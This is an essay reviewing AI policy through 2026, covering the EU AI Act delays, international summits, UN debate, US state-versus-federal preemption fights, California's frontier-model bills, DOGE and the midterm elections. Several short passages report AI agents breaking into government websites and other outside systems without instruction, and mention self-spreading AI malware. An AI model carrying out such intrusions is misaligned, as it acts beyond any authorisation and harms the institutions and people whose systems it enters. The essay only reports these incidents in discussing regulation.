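Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. So in December 2026 the bans and the duties for general-purpose models apply, but companies don't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The newest ban, on AI tools that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect three days ago.

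Companies also won some smaller concessions. They now have to support their staff's understanding of AI instead of ensuring it, and fewer products will count as high-risk because the law defines a "safety component" more narrowly. *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's announcement of the law, describes a direct exemption only for machinery. For toys and medical devices, the Commission can lift particular duties where other EU law already gives equivalent protection. Sinha overstated the final text when she wrote in June that the amendments exempted all three. The GDPR proposals, which Leufer considered the most consequential, are in a separate text, so the July law doesn't settle them.

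### What divides the two sides

The best argument for delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then another in August, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Leufer suggests the late standards were a pretext for delay. Companies could in principle have complied without them, but they would have had to guess what regulators would accept.

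Leufer was right to treat the two changes differently, because late standards justify more time but don't justify letting companies exempt themselves in secret. The new dates are also fixed, so the EU will have the same problem in December 2027 if the other standards are still missing.

The evidence on competitiveness is weaker. *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk* (Lazaro Cabrera, 2025) recounts that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, named the Act as a burden on the technology sector in his 2024 report on Europe's economy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed Europe's difficulties to underfunding, fragmented markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure. Neither side can measure what the high-risk rules cost or whom they protect, because those rules have never applied. Jahangir reported that the Commission prepared no impact assessments because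 it considered the changes "targeted and technical".

Critics also blame pressure from the United States. Jahangir cites a Politico report that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, met American technology executives in May 2025 and promoted the plans to simplify digital rules. According to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials after the proposal came out that it didn't go far enough and that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further digital reforms.

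The pressure was real, but it probably doesn't explain everything. In *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, Mügge and Saari (2025) had already asked whether Brussels was giving in to Trump or pursuing its own strategy. They suggested that looser rules might be meant to attract European firms into a new industrial policy, and they noticed considerable fatigue among officials who had found ambitious laws hard to enforce. The startups' letter four months later and Poland's formal proposal that June to "stop the clock" both fit their account.

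The result didn't satisfy people who wanted a lighter law either. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo still thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels merely bought itself time. This is a fair description of the changes to the high-risk duties, since most of those duties are the same as before and start later.

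### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Outside the EU, governments have mostly relied on voluntary agreements. At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. France signed but resisted the emphasis on security, preferring to discuss openness and innovation. The most substantial results of the voluntary approach were commitments by AI companies and new national AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

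After the second summit in Seoul, France got its chance to change the agenda when it hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. The Paris themes included AI in the public interest, the future of work, and culture. Alondra Nelson, who had served on the summit's steering committee, spoke at a dinner in the Élysée Palace the night before the closing session. The audience included US Vice President JD Vance. Tech Policy Press published the full text of her speech.

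In *Three Fallacies*, Nelson (2025) rejected the idea that AI exists to provide efficiency and scale. She accepted that AI can speed up growth, but called this a function of AI and said its purpose should be to benefit people. She also rejected the idea that societies must trade safety against progress, or rights against innovation, arguing that environmental standards had led to the catalytic converter and aviation rules had made aircraft safer. Finally, she denied that AI will inevitably bring public benefits. In her view, markets alone won't deliver them, so governments and civil society have to work for them, together with the people whose lives AI could change.

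Her claim about trade-offs is the most open to challenge. The examples show that good rules can encourage invention, but she chose successes, and a badly designed rule can still do more harm than good. Her last point is stronger, because even someone who thinks the AI Act is a mistake could agree that better models won't automatically improve healthcare.

Vance answered the next day, telling the summit that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warning other countries, and the EU in particular, against tightening their rules. Sixty countries, including China, agreed to the final statement. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, the first time either had refused at one of these summits.

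Several observers thought companies had too much influence in Paris. Mügge and Saari described technology chief executives discussing a "drastically simplified" regulatory framework with European leaders. *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* said that industry and governments were setting the terms of an AI race in private, outside the summit. A panellist from the AI Accountability Lab's *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest* complained that speakers hardly mentioned how large technology companies and powerful governments were undoing progress on rights. These complaints carry some weight because the critics broadly supported the summit's stated aim of AI in the public interest.

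India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and became the first country in the global South to do so.

### The UN and the Trump–Xi meeting

By September 2026, the Hugging Face break-in had made international control of AI a more pressing subject. On 11 September, Justin Hendrix moderated a panel in Washington about what governments should do immediately. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, were due to meet later that month. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations wanted the United States to return to its strengths in transparency, due process and accountability. Amba Kak's warning about empty certification came from the same panel. Miro Plueckebaum of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described technical tools for checking whether companies and states are doing what they claim, and Jack Shanahan of the Center for a New American Security argued for "rules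 of the road". According to Hendrix, the panel also discussed China's comparatively aggressive regulation of AI, which complicates the argument that American rules would let China take the lead.

Twelve days later, AI executives addressed the UN Security Council. In *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, Hendrix (2026) reported that the speakers included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Altman warned that people "could lose control of the future to AI". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the General Assembly that power was passing from governments to a few companies and individuals.

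Governments disagreed widely. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme of control", while China's ambassador called for cooperation and promised to promote AI development in other regions. Emmanuel Macron of France wanted independent countries to pool computing power and build a shared open-source frontier model. Spain's prime minister demanded strict regulation of technology oligarchs, but the vice president of Nigeria and the president of Argentina warned against too much control. Trump's objection matters most in practice because the United States is home to the companies whose executives were asking for help and can veto any Security Council resolution.

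The site's contributors that week mostly wanted the UN to look at issues other than runaway AI. Jenny Domino and Jen Weedon asked what AI is already doing to people and their rights. Alison Gillwald, who founded Research ICT Africa, said the unsupported claim that AI will be a "great equalizer" disregards African lives. Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment wanted more attention to the undersea cables that carry data for AI services.

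Trump and Xi agreed to keep talking about AI and to open a channel for discussing serious security incidents. Howard Fei, a graduate student at Johns Hopkins, had urged them to go much further and negotiate limits on self-spreading AI malware. A channel is useful once a government admits that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't help either side check on the other. Elisabeth Siegel of the Oxford China Policy Lab identified the same gap in her article for the site. Trump calls opposition to data centres a Chinese psychological operation, Chinese state media say the same of American safety warnings, and nobody can independently verify what the companies claim. Plueckebaum's tools would address this problem if they worked and both governments accepted them.

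### Britain's undecided law

Britain hosted the first summit but still has no law aimed at frontier models. Its new prime minister, Andy Burnham, says he will put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and develop a global code. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, sees no need for a bill at home. In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, Breese (2026) reports Narayan's claim that Britain has in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law makes training a frontier language model illegal.

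The lawyers Evie Breese interviewed didn't accept this. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was overstating the legal position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but that is different from a prohibition. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing knew of no leading case on the question. The closest is Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, an image-generation company, but Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain.

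Narayan's point about infrastructure is no stronger. He wants Britain to have more data centres so that it can build its own frontier models, and the government expects capacity to grow from 1.6 gigawatts in 2024 to between 3.3 and 6.3 gigawatts by 2030. The shortage is a poor substitute for a law because ministers are trying to end it.

The Getty case also suggests that a company may be able to train a model abroad and then offer it in Britain, a problem Narayan's argument doesn't cover. The High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim because Stability's model did not store the copyrighted works. The AI agents that reportedly attacked government websites in Australia, Canada and the United States this year came from American companies, and a ban on building such systems in Britain would not keep them out of British government websites.

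## Congress, the states and elections

The United States has no general federal AI law, so most binding AI rules come from the states. Since 2025, the White House, many Republicans in Congress and much of the technology industry have tried to change this through *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Tech Policy Press has covered each attempt, and most contributors who took a side wanted states to keep their power to regulate AI.

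### The moratorium and its successors

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025), in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, reported that Republicans had put the ban in a section on modernising federal computer systems. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget, and the placement was meant to help the ban meet that rule.

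Senator Ted Cruz and his colleagues therefore rewrote the measure to connect it to federal spending. A later version would have lasted five years and applied only to states that wanted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to The Markup (2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Hendrix noted that unions, faith groups, civil rights groups and state attorneys general had opposed it. Some Republicans did too. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against deepfakes of musicians, and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas celebrated the vote as a defeat for big tech. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption in general, though, because Cruz himself voted to remove the measure once it was clear that it would fail.

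President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has fought every federal move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

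Congress returned to the subject in June 2026 with a bipartisan draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have preempted state laws for three years, but only those on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Trahan had opposed the moratorium a year earlier, saying it would benefit the technology executives who sat behind Trump at his inauguration. The new draft's preemption was shorter and narrower than the moratorium, and the draft offered other measures in return. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) described one of them as an all-hands approach to governing AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an AI safety group still thought the draft did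 too little about advanced AI.

Safety advocates had the most to lose from that draft, which would probably have suspended much of what they had won in the states, because state laws on frontier models mostly regulate development. Laws against biased hiring software regulate use, so the draft would probably have spared much of what AI ethics campaigners had won.

By September the White House preferred voluntary commitments. Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that in late November the Computer &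 Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, was still arguing for preemption through a single national rulebook after defeats in the Senate and in Connecticut.

### One rulebook or fifty

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a moratorium in 2024. He told a House hearing that contradictory state rules would be costly and hurt small innovators most. This is a reasonable worry, because startups, unlike large companies, can't afford lawyers in every state.

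A better argument for a national rule is that one state can end up legislating for all the others. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. Brookings expects companies to follow California's frontier AI law across the country, since they are unlikely to keep separate safety practices for each state. People in Ohio may like the result, but they can't vote for the California legislators who passed the law. OpenAI made a related point in 2024 when it argued that the most serious risks from AI were a federal matter (Kohler, *All Eyes on Sacramento*, 2024).

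Supporters of state laws reply that the alternative to fifty sets of rules has so far been no rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the same hearing that the industry "has fooled us once" and that a moratorium would leave workers and children exposed. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the proposal "a great congressional inaction" because it would have stopped the states without replacing their laws. Stein and Harris (2025) also argue in a Tech Policy Press opinion piece, *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, that states have to regulate because the federal government has not acted.

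Both sides cite the history of privacy law. On Hendrix's podcast in 2024, the CalMatters reporter Khari Johnson pointed out that California passed a privacy law in 2018 despite calls to wait for Congress, which six years later had still not passed one. Obernolte, drawing the opposite lesson, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that states with their own laws feel "a creative ownership over their frameworks" and resist any federal law that would replace them. They could both be right, since states acted because Congress was slow, and then had laws of their own to defend against Congress.

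Obernolte's argument supports passing a federal law quickly, but it is a poor reason for a ten-year ban without one. Some of the moratorium's critics would accept national rules. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Hendrix that she wants a federal standard with civil rights protections, as long as states can still pass their own laws (Hendrix, 2026, *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI*). So the disagreement is partly about whether states should be able to go further than a federal law.

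The publication's news reports quoted both sides, but its commentary was less balanced. One opinion piece called the moratorium "short-sighted and ill-conceived" in its title. Readers seem to have encountered the case for preemption mainly in quotations from politicians, lobbyists and hearing witnesses.

### California's first attempt

California has gone furthest in regulating frontier models. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which in its final form applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, write safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut down any model they controlled. The attorney general could have sued developers who failed to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm. *A Look at California's Sweeping AI Safety Bill* (Alvarado, 2024)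 mistakenly gave the cost threshold as $10 million, the figure for modifying an existing model, which made the bill appear to cover far more companies.

On 23 August 2024 Tech Policy Press ran two articles attacking the bill from opposite sides and linked each to the other. Ben Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, which releases models that anyone can download and modify. In *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, Brooks (2024) argued that the bill would require developers of such models to do the impossible. They would have to guarantee that a model could not cause $500 million in losses even after a skilled attacker had spent $10 million modifying it, and trace an AI system's actions back to the underlying model. Brooks compared the tracing requirement to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. He expected developers to stop releasing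 open models rather than let a jury decide what "reasonable" meant.

Brooks had a commercial interest, but he identified a real conflict. A company can't recall a file that millions of people have downloaded. But "guarantee" overstates what the bill required, because a duty of reasonable care is weaker than a promise that nothing will go wrong. And if a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, the inability to recall it is also a reason for caution before releasing it.

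Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, who run a nonprofit called the Transparency Coalition, thought lobbyists had already gutted the bill. In *California SB 1047* (2024), they complained that Wiener had dropped a proposed enforcement agency and that the attorney general could now sue only after a model caused harm. They compared this limit to policing an offshore oil company only after a spill. Their second complaint was slightly overstated. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that the final bill also let the attorney general act on imminent threats to public safety.

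The people Alvarado interviewed also disagreed. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution had expected the industry's complaints to be overblown but decided after reading the bill that they were legitimate. Michael Cohen, a safety researcher at Berkeley, said that nobody serious doubted that criminals would use AI to hold hospitals to ransom. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the bill as a product of the "illusion of 'existential risks'". Cohen's example looks more prescient now that AI agents have broken into outside systems without instructions from criminals.

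Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He said the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

### The law that passed

Newsom then asked a group of researchers for recommendations, and Wiener revised his next bill, SB 53, to follow them more closely. Newsom signed it in September 2025. In *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, published the next day, Lima-Strong (2025) explained the law mainly as a compromise with wider support than its predecessor.

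| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No such requirement |
| State oversight | Safety plans go to the attorney general, who can sue over harm or imminent threats | Developers send summaries of catastrophic risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services |
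| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it concentrates on the biggest companies even more than SB 1047 did. That casts doubt on Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047. The bills' different requirements better explain the veto. The Carnegie Endowment notes that critics of SB 1047 had objected to new liability, shutdown duties and identity checks on cloud customers, whereas SB 53 lets companies fill in the details as best practices develop.

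Anthropic supported SB 53, and Meta and OpenAI responded politely to it. CCIA and other trade groups that have some of these companies as members still asked Newsom to veto it. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to any state regulating how companies develop AI and said it was talking to Congress about a federal standard. Stein and Harris, by contrast, criticized the researchers' report for avoiding the subject of liability. They wanted members of the public to be able to hold AI companies liable for harm.

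SB 53 partly shares the weakness that MacCarthy and Beier saw in most AI rules after the Hugging Face break-in, because it doesn't require a developer to publish its report on a model until the model is released. The safety framework and the risk summaries could cover earlier stages, but that depends heavily on what the developer chooses to include.

### Did AI ethics advocates support the safety bills?

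Alex Hanna told KQED that SB 1047 showed lawmakers paying too much attention to existential risk and too little to discrimination. She would have preferred a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations. On the podcast, Johnson agreed with her and pointed to AB 2930, a bill against discrimination by automated systems that failed in the same session (Hendrix, 2024, *What's Going On In California?*). He thought most legislators couldn't tell whether the person lobbying them came from AI safety or AI ethics. But he also said his sources in both communities wanted testing before release and protection for whistleblowers, both of which were in SB 1047.

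There was less sign of a split over SB 53. Consumer advocates praised it, and Deborah Raji, known for exposing bias in facial recognition, co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). That doesn't mean she endorsed the bill, and Lima-Strong's article doesn't quote anyone from Hanna's side of the field.

California's record in 2026 suggests that a legislature can pass AI safety bills as well as bills on discrimination and labour, although the failure of AB 2930 had made it look as though the safety bills were displacing the others. In his last month of bill signings, Newsom approved a system for certifying independent AI evaluators and a law that stops employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone. He also vetoed several bills that unions wanted, including one to restrict the replacement of mental health workers with AI, as Lau and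 colleagues reported.

### DOGE and the government's own AI

The federal government also decides how to use AI in its own work, often without any new law. The site's most-read article of 2025, Eryk Salvaggio's "Anatomy of an AI Coup", appeared in February, when Elon Musk's DOGE team was moving through federal agencies. Salvaggio argued that AI is most useful to politicians as an excuse. In his account, once officials say that AI can do a job, people discuss how the software would work instead of whether the staff should go. He thought DOGE was using the promise of efficiency to get around Congress, which has constitutional power over federal spending, and that automating a bureaucracy would also remove the deliberation that makes its decisions democratic.

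A month later Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, called DOGE's plan to push AI across the government "wildly dangerous". His article was the third most popular of the year, according to Hendrix and Lennett.

Some later events support them. In June 2025 ProPublica reported that a DOGE engineer had used AI to pick out Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Marwick (2026) recounts in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* that the tax, health and social security agencies began giving immigrants' personal data to immigration enforcement the same year. She blames DOGE for removing the barriers that had kept data collected for one purpose from being used for another.

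The data sharing was arguably the more serious of the two, and it needed very little AI. "Coup" also looks too strong in hindsight. By November 2025 the head of the federal personnel office said that DOGE no longer existed as a central body, and a year later voters took both houses of Congress away from the president's party. Salvaggio's point about excuses has held up better, because it applies to any official who wants to make a political decision look like a technical one.

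### Deepfakes in 2024

In September 2024 Hendrix and Johnson discussed three bills on political deepfakes that California's legislature had just passed. One let judges order people to take down deceptive material or pay damages, and another required large platforms to remove or label it within 72 hours. Hendrix said that this "seems like uniformly good news to me". Johnson thought the bills would probably cover a fake video of Kamala Harris that Musk had shared, but might not cover parody. Neither predicted that deepfakes would swing the election, but both largely assumed the laws were needed.

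The man who made the Harris video said it was a parody and sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down both of those laws. He found that the platform law was preempted by a 1996 federal statute that shields websites from liability for users' posts, and that the other law violated the First Amendment. Hendrix had warned listeners to expect challenges on free speech grounds.

The threat also turned out to be smaller than many had feared. In December 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a review of 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made most of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. The review misses cases that nobody detected, and it is weaker evidence about later elections because AI video has improved since then.

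### AI as an issue in the 2026 midterms

Two years later, candidates were talking about AI itself. In October 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls.

| Poll (2026) | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | Companies should stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 41% |
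| Quinnipiac, September | Companies should stop or slow down until their systems' safety can be evaluated | 77% | not published | not published |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac results differ even though the polls were only about a week apart. Quinnipiac offered a slowdown "until their safety can be evaluated", which is easier to support than one with no stated purpose or end. The wording may not explain the whole difference, because news of AI agents breaking into government websites came out while Quinnipiac was polling. All five polls found a majority for caution, but they don't show how much people would give up to get it, or whether people want the federal government or their state to act.

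On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. Alice Marwick, who studies social media and privacy, saw an "overwhelming voter mandate" to regulate technology. The winning candidates for governor of Texas and senator from South Carolina had campaigned for a moratorium on data centres, and Michigan's new senator wants a federal agency to regulate frontier models.

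Marwick also lists the cost of living, tariffs, abortion and the war on Iran among the causes of the Democratic victory, so it is hard to say how many votes AI changed. The exit poll also doesn't separate AI from data centres, and a voter who is angry about an electricity bill may have no opinion on how OpenAI tests its models.

Marwick's own agenda, drawn from interviews with other experts, mostly covers other issues. It includes making subscriptions easy to cancel, telling advertisers how many of their clicks come from bots, and updating the 1974 Privacy Act to stop federal agencies from sharing personal data freely or buying it from companies. Twenty-four states now have comprehensive privacy laws, and Marwick complains that this is confusing and gives some Americans more rights than others. The industry makes a similar argument against state AI laws, but she wants a federal law to strengthen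 protection. Because Trump has promised to veto Democratic bills, she recommends starting in the states.

Most new AI rules in the next two years will probably come from the states. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate, too few to overcome a filibuster alone and far too few to override a veto. Their leaders also haven't agreed on how to handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. At the state level, the party will have 30 governors, and it took full control of six more governments.

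Since the election, Republicans can no longer pass preemption without Democratic votes, and Democrats can't enact a national standard unless Trump signs it or many Republicans help override his veto. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is now possible. The Obernolte–Trahan draft is one model for a bipartisan deal. Democrats who have just won statehouses on promises to regulate AI and data centres may demand more in return than Trahan did in June.
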